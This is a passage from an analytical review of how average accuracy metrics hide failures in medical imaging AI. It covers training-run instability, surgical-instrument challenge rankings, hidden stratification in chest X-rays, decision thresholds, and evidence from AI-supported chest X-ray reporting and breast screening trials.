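The two papers agree about ordinary test data, although Jordan's conclusion that nearly all runs are equally good seems to contradict the findings of D'Amour and colleagues. D'Amour and colleagues found that their runs differed on ordinary photographs by about as much as chance would produce. Jordan found larger real differences on unfamiliar images, with a standard deviation of 0.257 points on sketches of ImageNet objects compared with 0.034 on ordinary photographs.

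Jordan concluded that a developer can usually train each design once, which is reasonable if future cases resemble the training data. D'Amour and colleagues instead wanted developers to test models specifically for the conditions of use, and a hospital whose scanner differs from the ones used for the training images has more reason to follow that advice. If several runs have the same mean performance but one does better on the new scanner, the developer can release that one without lowering mean performance. The difficulty is collecting enough images from the new scanner to tell whether that run is better or did well by chance.

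### One patient near a treatment threshold

Average accuracy can stay almost constant between training runs while the advice for a particular patient changes. Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, measured this by training each of several models 100 times and testing every trained version on the same 10,000 patients. Their first experiment used simulated patients, whose true risk is known, and a treatment threshold of 53%.

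The table gives results for patients with a true risk of 50% to 60%, after training on 5,000 patients. The spread is the width of the interval containing the middle 95% of a patient's 100 predictions. The flip rate is the chance that two runs give the patient opposite advice.

| Model | Spread, new seed | Flip rate, new seed | Spread, new training data | Flip rate, new training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
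| Logistic regression, standard solver | 0 points | 0% | 8.1 points | 11.6% |
| Logistic regression, random batches | 10.7 points | 13.4% | 11.6 points | 14.2% |
| Small neural network | 6.9 points | 7.9% | 12.4 points | 14.9% |
| Larger neural network | 9.5 points | 11.1% | 15.4 points | 17.3% |

With the training data fixed, these models had almost the same average log loss, between 0.517 and 0.520. The flips barely change overall scores because slightly more than half of the affected patients have the outcome whatever the model advises, so moving one of them across the threshold is nearly as likely to correct an error as to cause one.

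Miller and Blume recommend simpler models such as logistic regression when accuracy is similar. Their results only partly support this. When logistic regression was trained on random batches, as neural networks are, changing the seed altered the model's advice more often than it did for either neural network. With the standard solver, changing the seed never altered the advice, but changing the sample of training patients did. A prediction that stays the same across seeds can therefore still be uncertain.

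The harm from flips also depends on where they occur. In this experiment, almost none occurred in patients whose true risk was below 40% or above 60%. If the threshold is set where the benefits and harms of treatment balance, a patient close to it loses little on average from either decision. Patients may still object that their treatment depends on a random number, but this is mainly a matter of fairness and trust and adds little to the expected harm.

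The second experiment used records from GUSTO-I, a trial of heart-attack treatments in which 7% of patients died within 30 days. Logistic regression and a neural network were both 92% to 93% accurate, about what a model would get by predicting that everyone survives. Their average log losses were also close, at 0.21 to 0.23. The network's predictions varied more between runs, but much of this variation was among patients whose risk was far above the treatment threshold of about 7%. These patients' treatment would usually stay the same, although a doctor who relied on the exact percentage could be misled.

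Disagreement over a scan can be more serious, because the patient either has the disease or doesn't. In their main experiments, Lockfisch and colleagues trained four network designs 50 times on each of the five kinds of image. Runs of one design gave different diagnoses for only 1.2% of blood-cell images, while runs of another did so for 50% of breast ultrasounds. These shares overstate the risk to a single patient, because an image is counted even if only one of the 50 runs differs from the rest. Some images also got the same wrong diagnosis from every run, so retraining with a new seed or averaging the runs would not correct those errors.

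### Updates and published comparisons

A developer who retrains a product can change its answers without improving it. *Model Agreement via Anchoring* (2026) notes that industry calls this churn, and that it can disrupt systems built around the earlier model. Both Jordan and Lockfisch and colleagues discuss the rule of thumb that two runs disagree on about as many cases as one run gets wrong. The rule is rough, since in the ImageNet experiment by D'Amour and colleagues the error rate was 24% but two runs disagreed on only 16% of photographs.

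Suppose the rule holds for a detector that gives the wrong answer on 10% of scans, and a hospital runs it on 50,000 scans a year. Retraining the detector with a new seed would change its answer on about 5,000 of those scans. Accuracy would stay the same because 2,500 of the changes would correct errors and the other 2,500 would introduce new ones. Before releasing the update, the developer should run both versions on the same cases and check how serious the new errors are.

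Comparing models on a single training run each can rank them wrongly. Coakley and Gundersen describe two programs that find names in text, with published scores of 90.94% and 91.21%. When other researchers ran both with many seeds, the program with the lower published score did better. ResNet56 and ResNet20 differ by 0.86 points on average, but if their results follow bell curves, a researcher who trained each once would rank them wrongly about one time in eleven. More runs would fix that, but they wouldn't make up for a test set with too few severe cases.

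## Medical imaging benchmarks: failures that the average hides

Researchers in medical imaging often compare models in competitions called challenges. The organisers release images with reference answers for training, then rank each team's model on images they have kept secret. In one 2019 challenge, the organisers ranked the same models by typical performance and again by worst results, and the two rankings had different winners.

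### The surgical instrument challenge

*Robust Medical Instrument Segmentation Challenge 2019* (Roß, Reinke and colleagues, 2020) describes ROBUST-MIS, a competition to outline instruments in video from keyhole surgery. Software that tracks instruments may one day help guide a surgeon or a robot. The data were 10,040 video frames from 30 bowel operations at Heidelberg University Hospital. The organisers tested the models in three stages of increasing difficulty. For the third stage they held back all ten operations of one type, so no model had been trained on that kind of surgery.

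In the simplest task, a model had to mark which pixels belonged to an instrument. Ten teams submitted working entries. The organisers calculated a Dice score for every frame, counted a missing answer as 0, and ranked the teams in two ways.

The accuracy ranking compared every pair of models with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. This test takes the difference between the two models' scores on each frame, ranks the differences from smallest to largest, and adds up the ranks in favour of each model. A team's place depended on how many of its nine rivals it beat by a statistically significant margin. The robustness ranking used the 5th percentile of the Dice scores, which is a form of VaR. These are the third-stage results for the seven teams that did best on accuracy:

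| Team | Rivals beaten | Accuracy rank | 5th-percentile Dice | Robustness rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fisensee | 9 | 1 | 0.34 | 4 |
| haoyun | 8 | 2 | 0.52 | 1 |
| CASIA_SRL | 7 | 3 | 0.50 | 2 |
| Uniandes | 6 | 4 | 0.28 | 5 |
| caresyntax | 5 | 5 | 0.00 | 7 |
| SQUASH | 4 | 6 | 0.22 | 6 |
| www | 3 | 7 | 0.49 | 3 |

Team fisensee ranked first on accuracy but fourth on robustness, while haoyun ranked second on accuracy and first on robustness. The conflict was between results on typical frames and results on the worst ones. The mean Dice scores were 0.88 for fisensee and 0.89 for haoyun, so a hospital that compared only the means would have had no reason to prefer fisensee.

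The signed-rank test makes this possible because it uses the order of the differences and not their size. Suppose one model scores 0.01 higher than another on 90 frames out of 100 and 0.30 lower on the other ten. The first model wins the test with 4,095 of the 5,050 rank points, although its mean score is 0.021 lower. It would win by the same margin if it scored 0.80 lower on those ten frames.

Median scores also revealed little about the worst failures. The median frame's score, averaged over the teams, fell only from 0.88 in the easiest stage to 0.85 in the hardest. But four of the ten teams had a 5th percentile of 0.00 in the hardest stage, so on at least one frame in 20 their outlines had essentially no overlap with the instruments. The worst frames mostly showed instruments that were small, transparent, moving quickly or crossing each other. Blood and reflections, which the organisers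 had expected to be difficult, caused few problems.

The result depended partly on the measure. When Roß and colleagues scored how closely the outlines' borders matched, fisensee and haoyun tied for first place on accuracy, and haoyun again had the better 5th percentile, 0.63 against fisensee's 0.45. In the harder task of outlining each instrument separately, fisensee came first of seven on accuracy by Dice score but fifth on robustness.

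It isn't clear why haoyun had a milder tail, though its training loss, which puts extra weight on difficult pixels and images, may have helped. Averaging eight models did not give team fisensee the best result in the tail. The organisers warned that the many differences between entries make it hard to credit any single design choice.

### Would the same teams win again?

The organisers also warned that the robustness ranking was less stable than the accuracy ranking when they repeatedly resampled the test frames and recalculated both. One would expect this of a 5th percentile, which depends on few frames. Excluding frames without instruments, the simplest task had about 2,200 test frames in its third stage, so only about 110 were in the worst 5%. The frames came from ten operations, so one or two unusually difficult operations could have supplied most of the worst 5%.

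In *Challenge Results Are Not Reproducible*, Reinke, Grab and Maier-Hein (2023) rebuilt all seven entries for the harder task from the teams' written descriptions, trained them and ranked them again. Kendall's τ between the old and new rankings, which is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones, was 0.59 for accuracy and 0.40 for robustness. The team that had originally been second in both rankings came first in both, and the original robustness winner's 5th-percentile score fell from 0.31 to 0.04.

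By comparison, resampling the original test frames had barely changed the accuracy ranking (an average τ of 1.00) and had changed the robustness ranking only moderately (0.85). Stability under resampling is therefore weak evidence that a team's method would do equally well if somebody else trained it. Reinke and colleagues mainly blamed incomplete descriptions of the entries. For one entry, they couldn't work out the basic network design. Random differences between training runs may also have contributed, but the experiment can't separate the two causes. The researchers did not rebuild the entries for the simplest task, so the result for fisensee and haoyun in the table remains unchecked.

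A 5th percentile can also drop suddenly: if a model misses the instruments completely on 4% of frames, its 5th percentile may still be respectable, but at 6% it is zero. Reinke and colleagues pointed out that teams could therefore gain in the robustness ranking by choosing a more sensitive model, even one that marked more healthy tissue by mistake. That may be the right choice for a surgical robot, but it would raise a team's ranking even if it were not. CVaR would change more gradually as the share of missed frames increased.

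### How the scoring rule can pick the winner

The problem extends beyond one challenge. In *Is the winner really the best?*, Maier-Hein, Eisenmann and colleagues (2018) reviewed 150 biomedical imaging challenges held up to the end of 2016 and found a median of 20 test cases. The worst 5% of 20 cases is a single case, so at least half of these challenges could not have measured the tail of the error distribution.

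One study recalculated the rankings for all 56 tasks in the 2015 challenges where models outlined organs, tumours or other structures. One common measure was the Hausdorff distance, the largest gap between the model's outline and the reference outline, which a single stray pixel far from the organ can determine. A variant ignores the largest 5% of the distances. In one task, the model that ranked last of ten on the original measure ranked first on the variant. The tail here consists of points within one scan rather than whole scans, but the lesson for a buyer is similar, since a small change in how much of the tail counts can reverse a ranking.

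In some tasks, nearly every team's rank changed when Maier-Hein and colleagues changed how they combined results across cases, for instance from the mean to the median. Rankings by the mean were significantly more stable than rankings by the median. The mean also has the advantage of being sensitive to a few disastrous cases, unlike the median. An organiser who wants a tail measure does better to report it alongside the mean than to switch to the median.

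Even with the mean Dice score, the winner reliably kept first place under resampling in only 21% of the tasks. In one task, two-thirds of the losing teams could each have come first if a single test case had been left out. Rankings also depended on which expert drew the reference outlines. Four tasks had outlines from several experts, giving 13 pairs of experts to compare. Switching from one expert to the other changed the ranking for two of the 13 pairs under the Dice score and for eight under the 95% Hausdorff distance.

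In 82% of all tasks, the organisers did not explain how they treated missing answers. If they left these out of the average, a team could improve its score and hide its largest errors by submitting nothing for the most difficult scans. ROBUST-MIS prevented this by giving a missing answer the worst possible score.

These figures describe practice a decade ago. For its 2018 challenges, MICCAI, the conference that had hosted half of the reviewed tasks, used a structured form to ask organisers for their ranking method, their treatment of missing answers and their reasons for choosing each measure. Publishing the ranking method beforehand stops organisers from choosing it after seeing the results, but it doesn't solve the problem of small test sets, such as those with 20 cases.

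### Severe cases inside a broad label

A model can also perform badly on a group of severe cases that no one has identified. Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) called this hidden stratification in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*. A label such as "lung cancer" covers several kinds of tumour that look different and need different treatment. If the test set records only the broad label, the common kinds dominate the average.

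Their most worrying example was pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray. A radiologist reviewing the errors of a widely copied model noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it missed had no drain. The researchers then labelled every pneumothorax in the test set as having a drain or not.

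The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen diseased case a higher score than a randomly chosen case without the disease, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one. It had apparently learned to recognise the drain, a treatment for the disease, as well as the disease itself.

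In the test set, 80% of the collapsed lungs had a drain. Those patients were already under treatment and at much lower risk, while an untreated collapsed lung can kill. The average therefore gave four times as much weight to the treated patients, who needed the detector least, as to the untreated ones. A developer who wanted the lowest expected harm would have had to weight the two groups very differently, but could not have known this from the original labels.

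The same work found a smaller gap in a model that detects hip fractures. The model flagged 98.1% of 643 fractures, but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones and 91.1% of the 81 in the neck of the femur. The differences were statistically significant, but the exact rates are uncertain because they imply only about four missed fractures in the first group and seven in the second.

The group on which a model performs worst can matter less than other groups. On X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, a model that sorted normal from abnormal images had an AUC of 0.98 for images showing metal implants and 0.76 for those showing degenerative joint disease. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues thought this gap was unlikely to matter clinically, because degenerative disease is rarely urgent or unexpected. A developer maximising worst-group performance would have worked on degenerative disease first, so using this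 measure requires a judgement about harm, just as using the mean does.

There are three ways to look for such groups:

- A specialist can list the important kinds of case in advance and label them in the test set. This works only for kinds that the specialist thinks of.
- A specialist can look through the model's errors for a pattern, as the radiologist did with the drains. A rare but dangerous kind of case may produce too few errors to notice.
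- A computer can sort the cases into clusters that the network represents similarly, and a person can then inspect the clusters with the most errors.

Clustering worked well for the images of collapsed lungs. Drains appeared in 84% of the images in the cluster with few errors and in 17% of those in the cluster with many. Clustering failed for the X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands, where implants appeared in almost the same share of images in each cluster, 26% and 29%.

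Recent work still treats the problem as unsolved. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) notes that comparing results by age, sex or other recorded details can't reveal failures caused by image properties that hospitals don't record. It adds that clustering may miss these failures too, because training encourages a network to ignore irrelevant differences between images, so its internal representation may not contain the difference that explains the errors.

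### The best model, and the worst for up to 75%

*Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* (Jarvis, 2026), a January 2026 news article from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), reported a much larger failure of averages. It quoted the computer scientist Marzyeh Ghassemi as saying that the best average model "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The underlying research is valuable, but it doesn't show that a hospital's best model is the worst one for most of its patients.

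Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that, across many models and kinds of image, models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually also had higher accuracy on data from a new source. Where this holds, a buyer can choose a model by average accuracy and expect the choice to carry over to new data. The relationship was weaker for images of tissue, however. In *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) found real datasets where models with higher accuracy on familiar data tended to have lower accuracy on new data. They argued that earlier studies could have missed such cases by testing a biased selection of models.

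Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, looked for reversals within a new dataset. For chest X-rays, they trained 1,800 models on four public collections to detect whether an image had an abnormal finding, then tested them on 71,433 X-rays from a fifth collection, which came from a single institution. Over all the new images, the usual pattern held, with a correlation of 0.85 between accuracy on familiar images and accuracy on new ones.

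They then ran a search, called OODSelect, for a subset of the new images on which it did not hold. The search begins with a chosen subset size. It gives each image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to make this quantity as small as possible:

correlation between familiar accuracy and subset accuracy + λ × (chosen size − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the subset close to the chosen size. For the final check, Salaudeen and colleagues used models that were not used in the search. They counted a correlation of −0.3 or below as a reversal. The percentages in the news article are the sizes of the largest subsets that met this standard.

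The 6% comes from sketches of things such as guitars and horses. Among the medical datasets, the figures were 25% and 40% for tissue images from two hospitals and about 75% for the chest X-rays. The X-ray subset had 55,000 images, and the paper gives its correlation as −0.46 in one place and −0.60 in another. With 60,000 images the correlation was about zero.

These percentages come from a search for the largest reversal, so they can't be estimates of how many patients the best model would fail. A large subset that reverses the ranking is easy to find for any two models that make different errors. For example, if one model is right on 80 of 100 scans and the other on 70, and both are right on 60 of them, then only the better model is right on 20 scans. Removing 11 of those 20 leaves 89 scans, of which the better model gets 69 right and the other gets 70. The better model can therefore have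 nothing wrong with it and still do worse on 89% of the data.

With hundreds of models this is much harder, because the more accurate models must generally do worse on the same set of images, including models that the search never used. The smaller subsets give more convincing evidence. For 10,000 X-rays chosen by the search, about 14% of the total, the correlation was −0.99. It was 0.84 for random subsets of that size and −0.37 for the 10,000 images that models most often got wrong. The result also held, though less strongly, when the search and the check used different families of network. So there are many X-rays on which models with higher ordinary accuracy regularly do worse. Salaudeen and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the answer in the training collections but not in the new one.

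Still, with a correlation of −0.46, accuracy on familiar data accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the models' accuracy on the subset, so the top model doesn't necessarily come last there. The correlation also doesn't measure how much accuracy the better models lose on the subset, which could be a tenth of a percentage point or ten points.

A hospital that wanted the fewest errors would still do well to choose by average accuracy, since the correlation over all 71,433 images was strongly positive. It would have reason to choose differently if the subset contained the more serious cases. The paper reports that models with better overall performance did worse on patients with conditions of the pleura, the lining of the lungs. But one label for such conditions was only modestly more common in the subset, applying to 68% of its images and 61% of all images. The hospital also couldn't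 identify the subset before buying a model, because the search requires the right answer for every new image.

### Choosing a model by its worst group

A developer who knows which groups are important can use them to choose between models. Suppose a hospital tests two detectors on 1,000 collapsed lungs, 800 with a drain and 200 without, and both raise the same number of false alarms.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
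|---|---|---|
| Missed, with a drain | 40 | 80 |
| Missed, without a drain | 60 | 40 |
| Overall sensitivity | 90% | 88% |
| Sensitivity in the worse group | 70% | 80% |

A performs better on average, but B has better worst-group performance. B also has the lower expected harm if missing an untreated collapsed lung is more than twice as bad as missing a treated one, which it surely is.

Developers can also train a model to improve on the group where it performs worst. GroupDRO, a standard method, lowers the loss of whichever group currently has the highest loss. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that such methods need group labels for at least some of the data. Other methods need fewer labels, for example by retraining only the network's last layer or by concentrating on examples that are difficult for the model. In medical imaging, the details a developer has on record may still not match the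 groups in which the model fails.

Ghassemi's group also retrained medical imaging models to reduce differences in performance between groups of patients. According to MIT HST, a health sciences programme, this worked best when the test patients resembled the training patients, such as when both came from the same hospital. The gaps reappeared at other hospitals. Ghassemi told Lab Manager, a trade magazine, that the models that best balanced overall and subgroup performance on familiar data were not the best at this in new settings. A buyer therefore can't rely on a developer's claim to have closed a gap. The researchers advised hospitals to test outside models on their own patients.

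Small groups make the choice of model unreliable even when the hospital stays the same. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) tested several methods for correcting a model's reliance on misleading features, using non-medical images. The researchers chose between versions of a model by a group-based score on a validation set, a separate set of examples used for such choices. The chosen models consistently scored much better on the validation set than on the final test. On photographs of celebrities, a version chosen this way did worse on the test than another version.

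Some groups in the validation data were tiny, and one had only two images. A model that is right half the time on that kind of image has a 25% chance of getting both right, so a developer who tries many versions will probably find one with a perfect score by luck.

If the two pneumothorax detectors' misses are unrelated, a hospital would need about 300 cases of collapsed lung without a drain to have an 80% chance of confirming that B's sensitivity of 80% is better than A's 70%. If only one collapsed lung in five lacks a drain, the hospital would have to collect about 1,500 cases of collapsed lung or search its archive specifically for untreated patients.

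## Medical detection in clinical use: thresholds and missed serious disease

After choosing a detector, a hospital still has to decide how readily the detector should raise an alarm. This setting, called the operating point, can matter more than the choice of detector, because the same model may find most cancers at one threshold and almost none at another.

### The threshold probability and net benefit

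Suppose a patient has a probability q of having cancer. A false alarm costs F, which covers the worry, the extra scans and perhaps a biopsy. A miss costs M, the harm of finding the cancer late. If the clinic flags the patient, the expected cost is (1 − q)F. If it doesn't, the expected cost is qM. Flagging is cheaper when qM is larger than (1 − q)F, which is the same as

q > F / (F + M)

The right-hand side is the threshold probability, p. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, p is 1/20, and the clinic should flag everyone with more than a 5% chance of cancer. The formula also gives the relative harm implied by a chosen threshold. A clinic that flags patients only above 50% is treating a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, even if its staff don't believe they are.

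Net benefit compares detectors at the chosen threshold. Among n patients, let TP be the number with cancer whom the detector flags, and FP the number without cancer whom it flags. Compared with flagging nobody, the detector saves TP × M and costs FP × F. Dividing the difference by nM, and using the fact that F/M equals p/(1 − p), gives

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × p/(1 − p)

The detector with the highest net benefit also has the lowest expected loss, and to find it the clinic only has to choose p, not separate values for F and M.

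Published comparisons often use the area under the ROC curve (AUC) instead, which measures how often a detector ranks a patient with the disease above one without it, counting ties as half. The curve plots sensitivity against the share of healthy patients flagged at every possible threshold. In the invented results below, two detectors sort 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have cancer, into three bands.

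| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| High score | 70 with cancer, 20 without | 40 with cancer, 30 without |
| Medium score | 20 with cancer, 180 without | 58 with cancer, 270 without |
| Low score | 10 with cancer, 700 without | 2 with cancer, 600 without |
| AUC | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients, p = 5% | 79.5 | 82.2 |
| Net benefit per 1,000 patients, p = 20% | 65.0 | 32.5 |

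At a threshold of 5%, the clinic flags the high and medium bands of either detector. A finds 90 cancers with 200 false alarms, and B finds 98 with 300. B is better despite its lower AUC, and its advantage is equivalent to finding 2.7 more cancers per 1,000 patients with no additional false alarms. A has the higher AUC because it separates the high band from the medium one very well, but this doesn't help a clinic that flags both. A clinic with a threshold of 20% would flag only the high band and should choose A.

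### Misses that differ in severity

Net benefit counts every detected cancer equally. Suppose the ten cancers A misses all grow slowly and the two B misses are both aggressive. If the 5% threshold is right for slow-growing cancers, A is the better detector when missing an aggressive cancer is more than about 2.4 times as bad as missing a slow-growing one. The clinic can correct for this by weighting each cancer by its severity, but only if someone recorded the severity of each cancer in the test.

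The right threshold probability also depends on the disease. A collapsed lung justifies an alarm at a lower probability than an old fracture does. Yet *CT-Referenced Diagnostic Performance and Complementary Error Patterns of Artificial Intelligence* describes a chest X-ray system in routine hospital use that applied the same cut-off to eight kinds of finding, including these two. The maker had fixed it so that the system flagged only scores above 50 out of 100. Equal scores may not mean equal probabilities, so the maker could have allowed for severity in the scores themselves. But the hospital had no access to scores of 50 or below, so it could not have tried a lower cut-off.

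Patients also disagree about how to weigh missed disease against needless treatment. Stanford HAI's *Dialing in Patient Attitudes* (2022) describes a proposal by the ethicist Kathleen Creel and colleagues that doctors should see the probability itself and set the threshold with each patient, after a short survey of the patient's attitude to both harms. The article suggests a threshold of 90% or more for someone who badly wants to avoid treatment. Taken literally, a 90% threshold means that the patient considers an unnecessary follow-up nine times as bad as a missed cancer. Few people would agree to that if a doctor put it to them that way, so the survey answers need to be converted into relative weights for the two errors before anyone uses them to set a threshold.

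### Setting the threshold by the worst scenarios

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, choose the threshold with the lowest CVaR. They consider a company that sells a detector and may have to pay when the detector makes a mistake. Most missed cancers lead to no payment, but a few lead to very large ones. They propose that an insurer cover the company only if it uses that threshold, which the insurer would check through audits and a log of every decision.

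In a case study, Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki simulate 1,000 scenarios for a year of mammography. The detector's error rates are the same in every scenario, but the cost of each kind of error varies. For any threshold, conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the average annual loss in the worst 50 scenarios. They prove that CVaR is lowest when the threshold is still F/(F + M), but with the costs of a false alarm (F) and a miss (M) averaged over only the worst scenarios. In screening, a miss costs 10 times as much as a false alarm on average but 82 times as much in the worst scenarios, so the threshold probability falls from about 9% to 1.2%.

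| Aim of the threshold | Threshold probability | Exams flagged | Cancers found | CVaR above the minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screening: lowest CVaR | 1.2% | 15.9% | 67% | 0% |
| Screening: lowest expected cost | about 9% | 0.8% | 16% | 51% |
| Screening: highest accuracy | 50% | 0.01% | 1% | 77% |
| Diagnosis: lowest CVaR | 2.2% | 71.0% | 98% | 0% |
| Diagnosis: lowest expected cost | about 9% | 36.8% | 86% | 74% |
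| Diagnosis: highest accuracy | 50% | 11.9% | 61% | 297% |

The diagnostic setting covers women with symptoms or a suspicious mammogram, 15% of whom have cancer, compared with 0.8% in screening. The accuracy rows show that accuracy is a bad target for a rare disease, since a screening detector that flags nobody is right 99.2% of the time.

In the expected-cost row for screening, the detector finds 16% of cancers, which no screening programme would accept. The case study is mostly a warning against leaving patients out of the costs, and only secondarily an argument for aversion to risk. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki count only the company's costs. They charge $1,191 for the tests after a false alarm and assume that only 2% of missed cancers lead to a paid claim, so an average miss costs the company only about $12,000. If a hospital counted the harm to the woman and put it at about $100,000, minimising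 ordinary expected cost would give nearly the same threshold as CVaR.

With the safer threshold, the company's own expected annual loss in screening is $10.9 million, mainly because of some 7,700 false alarms. With the threshold that minimises expected cost, the loss is about $4.5 million on the same average costs. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki accept that a company already minimising expected cost in screening would be worse off under a strict rule. They suggest that insurers let such companies deviate from it or vary the premium with the threshold. A company that had been maximising accuracy in the diagnostic setting would gain a great deal.

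Greater aversion to risk can also lead to fewer alarms. If a hospital's worst scenarios are shortages, in which every false alarm uses up scarce beds or staff, minimising CVaR can raise the alarm threshold.

The tail in this method consists of expensive years rather than badly misread patients, so the method doesn't show whether a detector misses mainly aggressive cancers. Finding that out requires grading the missed cancers by how aggressive they are.

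### Chest X-rays graded by severity

Plesner, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Using AI to Identify Unremarkable Chest Radiographs for Automatic Reporting*, examined whether a commercial AI system could report normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. They collected X-rays of 1,961 adults from four Danish hospitals, and two chest radiologists who had not seen the system's output judged that 1,231 showed something remarkable. One chest radiologist then graded every finding that the system or the original hospital report had missed, rating each as critical, clinically significant or clinically insignificant.

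When the researchers set the system to the same sensitivity as the hospital reports, 87.2%, each missed 158 of the 1,231 X-rays, but the severity of those misses differed:

| Missed findings | AI system | Hospital reports | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | 27 (2.2%) | 14 (1.1%) | 0.01 |
| Clinically significant | 51 (4.1%) | 44 (3.6%) | 0.46 |
| Clinically insignificant | 80 (6.5%) | 100 (8.1%) | 0.11 |

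At equal sensitivity, the AI's errors were more serious, with nearly twice as many critical misses. A buyer who compared only sensitivities would have seen no difference. Plesner thought the likely reason was that radiologists read an image using information about the patient's clinical situation, which the system did not have. He concluded that a system that writes normal reports by itself has to be more sensitive than a radiologist (quoted in HCPLive's *AI tool can rule out unremarkable pathology on chest x-ray*).

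The threshold can make up for this. At a sensitivity of 95.4% or more, the system's rate of critical misses was no higher than the radiologists' 1.1%. It then missed about 57 X-rays in all, so it had to make only about a third as many misses as the radiologists to be sure of having no more critical ones. The price is that it can clear fewer normal X-rays:

| Sensitivity of the AI | Normal X-rays it cleared | Critical misses |
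|---|---|---|
| 98.0% | 52.7% | at most 1.1% |
| 99.0% | 47.1% | at most 1.0% |
| 99.9% | 24.5% | at most 0.1% |

The limits in the last two rows follow from the sensitivity alone, since critical misses can't outnumber all misses. At 99.9% sensitivity, the system misses about one abnormal X-ray. It would still have written the reports for 179 normal X-rays, about 9% of all the X-rays. At 98.0%, it would have written them for about 20%, which would reduce the radiologists' work much more, but the risk may or may not be larger than theirs.

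These figures come from twelve days of stored images, and one person graded the misses. The hospital reports had only 14 critical misses, so the rate the system has to match is uncertain. Plesner wanted hospitals to test one of the thresholds on new patients before using it widely, according to RSNA, the radiologists' society that publishes the journal.

*Performance of AI to exclude normal chest radiographs to reduce radiologists' workload*, a multicentre study, reached a similar result. At a threshold the researchers considered clinically acceptable, the AI identified half of the normal X-rays and remained very sensitive to urgent and critical findings. Since 29% of the X-rays were normal, radiologists would have about 15% fewer to report. The researchers stressed that this saving depends on the threshold and on how "normal" is defined.

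Hospitals can also use a detector to catch serious findings that radiologists miss. In *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, software compared its findings with the radiologists' reports on 25,104 X-rays from two institutions and flagged 5,289 disagreements. An external radiologist reviewed them all and found 47 X-rays with clinically relevant findings that the reports had left out. More than 99% of the flags revealed no such omission, which would be far too many false alarms if each one led to a scan. But each took about three seconds to dismiss, and the whole review took less than five hours. With F that small, the threshold formula gives a threshold low enough to flag almost anything. The count of 47 excludes findings that both the radiologists and the software missed.

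### Interval cancers in breast screening

In breast screening, an interval cancer is one diagnosed after a clear result and before the next screening. Interval cancers are often more aggressive or advanced than those found at screening, so their number is a better guide to serious misses than sensitivity. Kristina Lång, who led the largest trial, told Bloomberg that researchers use the interval cancer rate as a stand-in for breast cancer deaths, which take much longer to count (The Straits Times' *AI screening helps catch aggressive breast cancers earlier, Swedish trial finds*).

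That trial, MASAI, randomly assigned nearly 106,000 Swedish women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read every mammogram. With AI, a detector sent low-risk mammograms to one radiologist and high-risk ones to two, and marked suspicious areas. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the main results in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The counts of cancers found at screening come from ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026).

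| | With AI (53,043 women) | Without AI (52,872 women) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers that were invasive | 75 | 89 |
| Interval cancers over 2 cm (stage T2 or higher) | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive subtypes (not luminal A) | 43 | 59 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial aimed to show that AI-supported screening was not much worse, defined as less than 20% more interval cancers. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial narrowly met this goal, because the data are compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. An ecancer report says that AI reduced interval cancers by 12%, but a difference of 11 cancers among 106,000 women could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

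The results favour AI more strongly for severe cancers, which is reassuring given the concern that reading most mammograms only once would miss dangerous cancers. However, there are too few severe cancers for this to be conclusive. The gap is widest for the aggressive subtypes, where a rough calculation gives a ratio of 0.73 with a 95% interval of about 0.49 to 1.08. Gommers and colleagues present these counts as descriptive and don't claim a proven difference.

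The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but it is weaker evidence of fewer dangerous misses than it appears. Sensitivity is the share of all cancers, those found at screening plus interval cancers, that were found at screening. The AI group had 76 more cancers found at screening and only 11 fewer interval cancers. If interval cancers had stayed at 93, sensitivity would still have risen to 78.4%, a rise about two-thirds as large as the actual one. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Later screening rounds should show how many women benefited from the earlier detection.

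Interval cancers are also a blurred measure of a detector's errors, because many of them weren't visible on the earlier mammogram. Radiologists who look back at the images disagree about how many were:

- Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025), in *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, report visible signs in 37 of 119 Swiss cases, or 31%.
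- In the British cases in *A comparison of tumour characteristics of screen-detected and interval cancers*, radiologists had missed 12.9%.
- *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, which used a three-dimensional kind of mammogram, counted 17% of 46 cases as plain misses and another 22% as showing small but significant signs.

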